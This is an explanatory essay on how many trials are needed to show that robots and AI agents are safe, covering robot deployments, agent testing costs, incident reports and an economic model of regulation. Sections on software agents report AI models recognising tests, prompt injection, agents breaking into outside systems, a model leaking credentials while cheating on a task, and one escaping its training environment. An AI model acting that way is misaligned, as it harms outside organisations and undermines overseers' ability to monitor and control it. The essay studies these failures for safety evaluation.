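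In November 2025, the American company Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Digit worked in an area closed to people, so the total is evidence that it handles totes reliably, not that it is safe around people. Another American company, Figure, reported the same month that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts.

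Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, so a robot that only just met it would misplace about 900 of 90,000 parts. A factory can tolerate that error rate in placing parts, but not a robot that hits a worker 1% of the times it reaches past one.

One possible safety benchmark for robots that work alongside people is the ordinary rate of workplace injury. US private employers recorded 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked in 2023, or one every 83,000 hours. To show that a robot injures the person beside it no more often than that, a company would need about 250,000 hours of shared work without an injury. Figure's whole deployment at BMW amounts to 0.5% of that total. Two hundred robots with the same workload would reach it in 11 months, if someone worked beside each of them throughout. The benchmark is lenient, because it would let the robot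 alone cause as many injuries as all other workplace hazards combined.

Neither Agility's announcement nor Figure's gives both the hours robots spent within reach of people and the number of injuries and near misses, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. Developers of automated cars have to report crashes to a federal regulator, but humanoid makers had no similar duty in 2025, so the public learns about incidents mainly from videos and a lawsuit.

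In February 2025, a video from a festival in China showed a Unitree robot lurching towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. That November, Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his claims false. The allegations concern how badly a robot could hurt someone, so even if they are true, they don't establish how often injuries would happen.

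### Safety standards for robots that can fall

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, includes limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch workers. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots. Both standards rely heavily on a protective stop, which halts the robot when something goes wrong.

A two-legged robot is harder to stop safely if it has to move constantly to stay upright, because cutting its power may make a 60-kilogram machine fall on someone nearby. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively balance. Such a standard can require a controlled way to sit or kneel down, or a minimum distance from people. These requirements can make serious injuries less likely even before a robot has a long record of use, but a company would still have to check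 how often the controlled stop works on a wet floor or while the robot is carrying a heavy box.

### Home robots and their remote operators

The company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, in October 2025. It charged $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned its first US deliveries for 2026. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering and tendon-like drives, which should make a collision less harmful. The company opened orders without publishing an injury rate or the number of hours the robot had spent in homes.

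When NEO did not know how to do a chore, its owner could book a 1X employee to control it remotely through its cameras. The owner had to approve each session and could block off rooms. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before the launch and reported that a person controlled it in every task she saw.

A good safety record from remotely operated home sessions reflects the robot and its operator together, just as Tesla's supervised miles reflect both the software and the driver. If the operator later oversees ten robots instead of one, or stops supervising them, the earlier record may no longer apply. Remote control can also add risks, because the operator sees the room through a camera, with a short delay, and may not notice a toddler behind the robot. Home hours would need labels showing whether the software or a person was in control to be useful as safety evidence.

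A small beta test in homes also reveals little about rare injuries. Suppose the limit is one injury every 100,000 hours. Showing that a robot stays below it takes 300,000 hours of use without an injury. Fifty homes that each used a robot for two hours a day would need about eight years to reach that total. Ten thousand homes would need 15 days, but all of them would have the robot before anyone knew whether it met the limit. A robot that only just met the limit would injure three people on average in those 15 days.

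### Why every run on a real robot is expensive

A simulated task can be run thousands of times overnight, but each run on a real robot takes as long as the task itself, and someone must then put the objects back in place. If a run and its reset take three minutes and the technician costs $40 an hour, each run costs $2 in labour, so 3,000 runs cost $6,000 and take 150 hours. Testing for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 runs, $600,000 and 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's full-time work. If the robot also falls once every 500 runs and each repair costs $1,000, the total cost doubles.

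Researchers therefore make do with few runs, often between 10 and 50 per task in papers on robot learning. Twenty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Small samples also make it hard to compare *policies*, the software that turns what a robot senses into movements. If a new policy succeeds 80% of the time and the old one 70%, 50 runs of each give only about a 30% chance of showing that the new one is better.

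### Stopping once the evidence is enough

Researchers can save runs by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. But checking the usual statistics after every few runs does not work, because each check adds another chance of a false result. If two policies are equally good and a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten batches, one will appear better about 19% of the time. *AnyRank* (2026) links this problem to "p-hacking", or analysing data in different ways until something looks significant.

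*Sequential testing* allows repeated checks by demanding stronger evidence. In the classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a running score. Suppose the old policy is known to succeed 60% of the time and the question is whether a new one succeeds 80% of the time. The test goes as follows:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each success, the tester multiplies it by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, because a success is more likely under the better rate.
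3. After each failure, the tester multiplies it by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.
4. If the score reaches 19, the tester accepts the new policy. If it falls to 1/19, the tester rejects it.

These limits keep the chance of either mistake to about 5%. Eleven successes in a row, or five failures, are enough to decide the result. The test takes about 30 runs on average, compared with 54 for an equally reliable test with a fixed number of runs.

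Comparing two policies is harder when nobody knows either success rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test for this case, called STEP, which needed up to 32% fewer runs than the best earlier sequential methods. STEP records only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses partial scores, which provide more information per run. For example, a robot that clears most of a table before dropping a plate gets some credit.

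That study compared policies, giving each at most 50 runs per task on real robots and 200 in simulation. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by up to 50% on hardware and up to 70% in simulation. Across all the hardware tasks, the procedure with the fewest runs needed 260 per policy and the one with the most needed 426, or 520 and 852 for both policies together. At three minutes a run, the difference is about 17 hours of a technician's time.

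Stopping early saves fewer trials when a laboratory compares many policies at once. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and each comparison needs more evidence to limit the chance of a false result in any of them. *AnyRank* adapts methods for handling many comparisons so that they also work when testing can stop early.

Sequential testing does little to reduce the number of runs needed to show that a good robot is safe. With a benchmark of one injury in 1,000 runs, each clean run raises the score by at most 0.1%, even when the test compares that benchmark with a robot that never hurts anyone. Reaching a score of 20, which corresponds to 95% confidence, still takes about 3,000 clean runs. Sequential testing saves far more runs on bad robots. If the test allows no injuries, a robot that causes one every 100 runs would fail after 100 runs on average. The tester could stop there instead of completing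 all 3,000 runs and perhaps injuring 29 more people.

### Who pays at each stage

In fenced-off trials, the manufacturer pays for nearly everything, including prototypes, technicians and broken parts. Its investors accept this because the trials also train the robot. Drone manufacturers also cover their own costs while they wait for regulators to decide what to require, and taxpayers fund the regulators' work.

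An industrial customer takes over part of the cost once the robot does useful work. GXO pays for Digit through a subscription, and a factory that hosts robots supplies floor space and staff and sometimes loses production. These customers can demand a fence, a trial period or the right to return the robot, and they have safety staff to judge its record. The workers beside the robot have less say, although they at least receive training and can report near misses.

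An early buyer of a home robot pays $20,000 and supplies the test site, the training data and much of the supervision. Many buyers will accept this knowingly because they want the product early or need the help. But without a published number of test hours, they are poorly placed to judge the risk. Tesla's customers also pay to test its driving software, but they can compare it with decades of crash statistics. No one has collected comparable figures on how often people doing the same chores as a home robot injure someone else in the room.

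Guests, children and neighbours under a flight path pay nothing in advance and sign no contract, but they may be harmed if something goes wrong. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping the early robots slow, light and away from children, but these limits make the robots less useful to the buyer who is paying for the trial.

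## Software agents, where runs are cheap and realistic trials are not

Software agents carry out tasks such as writing code, answering customers or booking travel by operating other programs. Test runs are cheap mainly because they take place in artificial settings, without real customers, attackers or company systems. In these settings, software agents should be the easiest autonomous systems to test, because a failed run damages no robot and thousands of copies can work at the same time. Trials in realistic conditions are slower and can harm outsiders.

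### The price of a run

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates what it costs to check that an update has not made an agent worse. Detecting a fall of 10 percentage points in the success rate on one kind of task, with 95% confidence and 90% power, takes about 100 runs. A company that tests 50 kinds of task therefore needs about 5,000 runs. A complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15 in fees, so each check costs $25,000 to $75,000, more than many teams spend in a month running their agents for customers.

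Even this estimate is low. A hundred runs are enough if the old version succeeded 90% of the time and the testers know that rate exactly. If they have to measure both versions, they need about 210 runs of each. Testing 50 kinds of task also produces false alarms. If each task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged agent has a 92% chance of appearing worse on at least one task.

Bhardwaj proposes ways to spend less on testing. Sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in the paper's experiments. Another method compares how the agent worked, including its tool use and reasoning, instead of recording only success or failure. It had an 86% chance of detecting changes that tests of the success rate alone never detected. This is useful after an update, but it shows only that the agent behaves differently, not whether the difference is dangerous.

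Checking for rare harms takes far more runs than checking a success rate. If none of the 5,000 runs included a harmful action, such as deleting a customer's files, the rule of three would only put the rate of such actions below about 1 in 1,700. The table extends the calculation to lower rates. It uses a price of $10 for a complex run and 3 cents for a simple one. The 3-cent figure is the average Bhardwaj paid per run, over 7,605 runs across five models.

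| Rate of harmful actions to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at 3 cents a run | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $90 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $9,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $900,000 | $300 million |

A popular agent might need to meet the standard in the bottom row of the table. If it handles a million tasks a day, one harmful action per 100,000 tasks means ten harmful actions daily.

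The largest developers could easily afford $3 million. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. If each run lasted half an hour and 10,000 copies of the agent worked at once, all 300,000 runs would finish in 15 hours. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model might not be able to afford the runs, but it has the same need to know how often its product does harm.

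### Why more runs may not help

Few testers have 300,000 different tasks to give an agent. Suppose they write 500 tasks and run each one 600 times. If runs of the same task have a correlation of only 0.1, Kaur's correction for clustered trials reduces the 300,000 runs to the equivalent of about 4,900 independent ones. If none of the runs caused harm, the testers could then conclude only that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,600, instead of 1 in 100,000. Further repetition would barely improve this, because at that correlation 500 tasks can never be equivalent to more than 5,000 independent trials. The testers would do better to write new tasks, although that costs more than rerunning old ones.

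Developers also have to check runs for harm, because an agent that copies a password into a public file may still complete its task and pass the test. If a person spent ten minutes checking each run, 300,000 runs would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and cost another $3 million at $60 an hour. Developers therefore use other AI models to check most runs, but these models miss some harmful actions.

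A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, warned that this could have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. If a model recognises a share q of the tests and behaves well in all of those, and the checkers miss a share m of the harmful actions in the rest, then n clean runs carry the information of only:

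n × (1 − q) × (1 − m)

If the model recognises 90% of tests and the checkers miss half of the harmful actions, 300,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 15,000 runs with unrecognised tests and perfect checkers, which puts the rate of harm below 1 in 5,000 runs. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs can set an upper limit on the rate of harm in real use. Repeating the same tests does not reveal how often the model recognises them. Testers have to find this out in other ways, such as making the tests harder to tell from ordinary work or examining the model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test.

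Attackers create a different problem because they choose what the agent encounters. They can hide instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow, which is called *prompt injection*. The rate of harm from such attacks is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose one attack in ten succeeds. If the agent meets an attack in one task in 10,000, it does harm once in 100,000 tasks. If the agent becomes popular and attackers target one task in 100, it does harm once in 1,000 tasks, even though neither the agent nor its users have changed.

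A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each variation of an attack has a 1% chance of working and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries 300 variations has a 95% chance that at least one works. The attacker can then use it on every copy of the agent. A self-driving car's record would also be hard to interpret if other drivers studied the car's weaknesses and crashed into it on purpose.

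Finally, the system changes quickly. Bhardwaj describes a customer support agent that routes 93% of requests correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier of the underlying model has updated it without notice. The agent's developer would have changed nothing, and so would have had no prompt to run a new test. A developer that repeated the $3 million test for a new version every month would spend $36 million a year, and each record would describe a version that customers were about to stop using.

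### Browser agents for a few users at first

Releasing an agent to a small group gives it real tasks, which laboratory tests do not. Some of the first agents that could use a web browser reached the public this way. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator to US subscribers who paid $200 a month. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude for Chrome to 1,000 subscribers, saying that internal tests could not reproduce the way people browse.

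Anthropic first tried to trick the agent in 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% of the time with them. Because some cases were similar, they count as somewhere between 29 and 123 independent trials. That is enough to show that attacks were a serious problem, but far too few to show that successful attacks had become rare.

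The pilot could show how the agent handled ordinary websites, which mistakes annoyed people and whether users understood its requests for permission. It could reveal much less about rare harm. Even if none of the 1,000 users had suffered a serious loss, the rate among similar users over the same period could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30,000 people out of 10 million. A pilot this small also provides little evidence about attacks, because criminals have little reason to design one for 1,000 potential victims.

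Both companies also made their agents ask for approval before some risky steps, such as buying something. This protected the first users, but it means a good record reflects both the agent and an attentive user, as Tesla's supervised miles do. Early users were probably more careful and technically skilled than later ones. By December 2025, Anthropic had opened Claude for Chrome to all its paying subscribers, and the agent ran on newer models than the one the first 1,000 people had tried.

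### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos much more tightly because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against developing superhuman AI, compare its ability to that of a national government's hackers. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to a preview version to find and fix flaws in important software. The programme began with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

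At $10 a run, $100 million would pay for 10 million runs. If the runs were independent and all were checked and found harmless, they would imply a rate of harmful actions below about 1 in 3 million. But the runs came from about 50 organisations, each with its own software, staff and safeguards, so runs from the same organisation would have much in common. If no organisation had a serious accident, the strictest reading, which treats each organisation as one trial, is that fewer than about 6% of similar organisations would have one.

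The programme was well suited to finding out how many flaws the model could discover in real software and how it behaved when experts supervised it. It also gave those experts a head start on repairs, which was useful whether or not anyone learned about the model's safety. But Anthropic had chosen these experts because they would use the model for defence, so their results could not show how much damage criminals would do with it, or how often it would make dangerous mistakes for someone who did not understand its work.

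*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the delay of Mythos among safety measures that had cost the company commercially. Customers outside the programme, including smaller companies with flaws of their own to fix, also had to wait for a model that could have helped them.

A staged release also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before it begins. Developers run new models many times during training and testing, and in 2026 some of those runs harmed people who had never used the product.

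### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running for research broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the incident involved compromised accounts on four services. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Yudkowsky and colleagues also mention a test in which an Anthropic model manipulated people.

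In its own tests, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Every run was therefore a real-world trial, and nobody had asked the organisations the models reached for permission. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic told Congress the mistake was the main cause of the incidents, a statement it later retracted. In September, the company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

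Both explanations are partly right, and they call for different remedies. A correctly isolated test would have protected the outside organisations but left the models just as reckless. The usual worry is that a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, which makes the results look too good. These models may instead have taken more risks because they believed that nothing around them was real. If so, some misbehaviour in tests would not occur in ordinary use, and testers cannot mark every result down by the same amount.

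TechSpot describes several other incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. In June, one agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, but the authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Other agents obtained data from the US Census Bureau without authorisation and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An internal model published a researcher's access credentials while trying to cheat on a mathematical task.

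Most of the known harm was limited, and some of the information was already public. But the three-month delay in Australia shows that a clean record can be weak evidence, since an analyst would have counted the Medicare run as clean in July or August. The list of incidents also doesn't include the total number of runs, so it does not give a failure rate.

### What the incidents cost OpenAI

OpenAI slowed its work twice. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. In mid-August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs could not restart until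 engineers moved them to more secure systems.

The company also expanded its monitoring, which had missed some training and other runs in which models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are supposed to stop a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the runs it covers. At that rate, 300,000 runs at $10 each would cost $3.6 million instead of $3 million.

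Part of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning. Research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

The new system's first major test came on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

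OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other uses of those models with tools, until October 1. TechSpot reports that the company planned to restart training of the model involved from the beginning with better alignment, giving up some of the computing time it had already paid for. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

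The eleven-day pause was much shorter than Uber's nine-month halt to road tests after Elaine Herzberg's death, but it was long enough to matter in a field where competitors release new models within weeks. It also shows how one incident can delay unrelated tests, because they all run inside the same containment system.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described what had changed. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Employees are the first users in this staged rollout, and people outside the company are at risk if the model can reach them.

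OpenAI's investors ultimately pay for the lost time, the extra security and the monitoring. Hugging Face and the other organisations had to investigate what the agents had done and secure their own systems, though they hadn't agreed to take part in a test. Government agencies had to do the same at taxpayers' expense. Congress also spent time on the incidents. At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks report that by November AI companies also faced lawsuits over loss of control of their systems, so courts may yet shift some of the cost back to the developers.

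### A trial with 153 people in a biology laboratory

Some risks depend on what people do with an AI model, so measuring them requires human participants. For example, a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. Such tests do not measure whether a beginner could use the answers to do the physical work.

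Active Site, a research organisation, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work and reported the results in February 2026. METR published an account by one of the researchers. Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly gave some of them access to AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The participants spent eight weeks on basic molecular biology tasks in a laboratory. The models seemed to help with individual steps, but they had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks, which surprised most experts.

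The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, which would pay for 190,000 agent runs at $10 each. Tests that only ask a model questions can cost as much, and the researcher cites one set of biology questions that cost $2.9 million. Finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money, because it took four people more than a year to design the tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit the participants and run the study.

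With so few participants, the trial could detect only a large effect. Suppose 5% of novices would complete all the tasks without AI. If the models raised this to 20%, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they doubled it to 10%, the chance would be only about 20%. Detecting the smaller increase with 80% power would take about 860 participants. At the same average cost per participant, that trial would cost nearly $11 million, although the true figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

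Companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running, so its result describes how well novices could use the models of mid-2025. People who read it in 2026 already had access to better ones. Even without an update, the tested models could become more helpful, and so more dangerous, as people learn to use them and other companies build tools around them. About 40% of the participants, for example, never uploaded an image, though this might have helped them find out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

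The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using them to check how well quicker tests predict what people can do. Testing several models at once would be efficient, because adding another costs little once the participants are there. AI companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. But a model could be in public use for months before a trial showed it was dangerous. The researcher accepts this delay only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which it cannot do after people have downloaded the model.

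The trial also measured a stand-in for the real danger, since completing routine tasks under supervision is far from making a weapon. Teams of experts pose a different risk from lone novices, and the researcher expects trials with experts to be much harder because there are fewer experts to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

### METR's review of the evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* on the models it had developed or used between February and July. The company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had taken 11 months to notice a gap in a safeguard against misuse in chemistry and biology.

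Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case more than a count of failures. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that Anthropic's tests would probably have found severe misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the tests had missed it. Part of the argument is that earlier Anthropic models had not shown such problems. This is like counting miles driven by old software as evidence that new software is safe, and it has the same weakness. The report acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

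In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

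This supports a much weaker claim than Waymo's driving record does. Waymo's evidence gets stronger with more miles, but METR's conclusion depends on the limits of the models, so each more capable version weakens it, however many clean runs earlier versions completed.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. After seeing examples that the public version left out, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but readers have no way to learn about a review that a company vetoed.

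An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reassuring about harms that would show up quickly in ordinary use. For a catastrophe that would affect everyone, however, millions of conversations may count as very few trials, because they all share one model and one set of safeguards. If exposure is measured in weeks of public use, four weeks without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about three a month.

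METR had much better access for a second assessment, published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the *Risk Report* and extensive other data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests of the models' ability to automate R&D could no longer settle whether they had, because the models had reached the top of the scale, and running the tests more times would not show how far beyond it they had gone.

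Better access did not allow the public to check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. A robotaxi company can publish its miles and crashes without revealing how its software works, but evidence about how AI speeds up research may itself help competitors.

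Access would matter less if researchers agreed on how to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra also argues that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

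OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any of the most advanced training runs continues, but describes a full safety case as a goal. OpenAI doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A drone maker can fly the same aircraft for the required number of hours, but an AI developer has to decide whether to continue a training run before there is a finished model to test.

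## An economic model of when developers test, shorten tests or skip them

A developer that controls its own testing has to decide how many people to expose to a product before it knows whether the product is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this decision for one company with a new algorithm. The model shows when a developer would release a product untested, and how the size of a voluntary test depends on what the developer learns from each tester. Based on the model, the economists prefer compulsory tests to taxes on harm.

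### Two periods and a test

The model has two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first, the developer sells the algorithm to everyone or to a test group. Customers pay for it, and their use may harm other people. The test may then reveal how harmful the algorithm is, or it may reveal nothing. In the second, the developer sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it.

Each tester counts as one trial here. Four quantities determine the size of the test:

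- N is the population.
- κ (kappa) is the number of users who have to take part for the developer to learn for certain. A low κ means high sample efficiency for the people judging the algorithm.
- α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, describes how learning rises with the size of the group. When α is low, the first few testers reveal most of what there is to know.
- Λ (lambda) is the value of the information, per member of the population, divided by the cost of adding one tester.

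With m people in the test group, the chance of learning is:

π = (m / κ)^α, up to a maximum of 1

If α is 0.5, a group one-quarter the size of κ has a 50% chance of giving an answer. The remaining quantity, Λ, is:

Λ = [β / (1 − β)] × G / c

Here β is the weight the developer gives to the second period, G is the profit per person it expects later if the test gives an answer, and c is its expected loss on each tester today. Suppose the two periods matter equally, so β is 0.5. The developer charges $20 per user but expects to bear $70 of harm, so c is $50. It sees a 10% chance that the test will show the algorithm to be good enough to earn $10 per person, so G is $1. Λ is then 1/50, or 0.02. In a population of one million, a test that is certain to give an answer is worth $1 million to the developer, which equals its expected loss on 20,000 testers.

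### How sample efficiency changes the test

Measured in the cost of one tester, a test on m people brings the developer ΛN × (m/κ)^α and costs it m. The developer adds people until the next one would cost more than the extra chance of learning is worth. This gives the paper's formula for the test group:

m = κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1 / (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

The rest of this paragraph is derived from that formula. While κ is below αΛN, the developer tests on exactly κ people, so the less informative the test, the more people it includes. Once κ passes αΛN, certainty costs more than it is worth, and the test group shrinks as κ grows. If α is 0.5, Λ is 0.02 and N is one million, the turning point is at κ = 10,000.

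| Users needed to learn for certain (κ) | Test group | Chance of learning | Value of the test to the developer, after its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% | $750,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | $500,000 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| 40,000 | 2,500 | 25% | $125,000 |

The tests in the first and third rows are the same size, but one always gives an answer and the other does so only half the time. The number of testers alone is therefore a poor guide to how careful a developer has been.

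If this developer learns nothing from the test, it withdraws the algorithm, because it already expected to lose money on every user. Poor sample efficiency therefore keeps products off the market, including some good ones, but does not lead this developer to release a product it considers dangerous. Slow studies seem to have had a similar effect on cancer drugs, discouraging companies from developing some of them.

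Beyond the turning point, the higher α is, the more the test shrinks as κ rises. Doubling κ cuts both the size of the test group and the chance of learning by about 16% if α is 0.2, 50% if α is 0.5 and 94% if α is 0.8.

The gradual decline also depends on small tests being unusually informative for their size. This is doubtful for rare harms, because the chance that a small group experiences one rises roughly in proportion to the group's size. A developer that stops a failure-free demonstration halfway has not met the standard at all. In both cases, the developer in the example would run the full test while κ was below 20,000 and skip it entirely above that, without a shortened test in between.

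In this model, shortening a test means using fewer people. Every test takes one period, whatever its size, so the model cannot represent a developer that ends a test early because a rival plans to launch soon.

### Why a developer skips the test

The developer skips testing and releases the algorithm to everyone at once if the price is at least as high as the share of the harm that it expects to bear. This decision does not depend on κ, so the developer would skip even a test that needed only 100 people.

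That share can be tiny. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer that bears none of the harm to others and one that bears as much as a single household. Suppose each user pays $20 and causes $50 of harm, spread evenly over a million households. Society loses $30 per user, but the second developer's share of the harm is one two-hundredth of a cent. It would volunteer for a test only if it expected each user to cause more than $20 million of harm.

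Real developers test far more readily than this, so they must either expect to lose more than one household would, for example through lawsuits or lost customers, or care about the harm itself. The $70 in the earlier example makes sense only for such a developer. The economists mention Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as a voluntary test of the kind they model.

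The model leaves out fixed costs, such as designing a study or building a test site. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with these costs, some algorithms would be neither tested nor released. κ would then affect whether a test happens. With a fixed cost of $150,000, the developer in the table would still run the test if κ were 20,000. If κ were 40,000, it would shelve the product without testing it, because it would expect to lose money by releasing it.

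A regulator who counts everyone's losses would require tests for more products, but on fewer people. Each tester causes larger losses for society than for the developer, and the model assumes that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator. If Λ is 0.01 for the regulator and 0.02 for the developer, and κ is 20,000, the regulator wants 1,250 testers and the developer wants 5,000. The required test in this model is therefore an upper limit on the number of testers, which protects the public from a test that is too large. California instead sets a minimum number of miles, which guards against a test too small to show much.

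### Why taxes on harm can fail

Economists often recommend charging companies for the harm they cause so that they take it into account. In the model, this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose they disagree. The developer earns $20 per user and must later pay for all the harm, which it expects to be $10 per user but the regulator expects to be $30. The developer expects a profit of $10 per user, so it releases to everyone, while the regulator expects society to lose $10 per user.

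The regulator could instead charge $30 per user in advance. That would prevent the full release, but the test could still be too large. A developer that thinks a good result has a 40% chance values the information four times as highly as a regulator who puts the chance at 10%. With α at 0.5 and a large κ, the developer would test on 16 times as many people as the regulator would choose. A single tax rate could correct this only on average, and if the regulator adjusted the rate to each developer's beliefs, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

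Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a required test followed by approval. The regulator allows immediate release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of testers, sees the results, and either approves the algorithm or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the limit. Financial regulators already use "sandboxes", in which companies test products on a limited number of customers. The UK introduced the first in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed.

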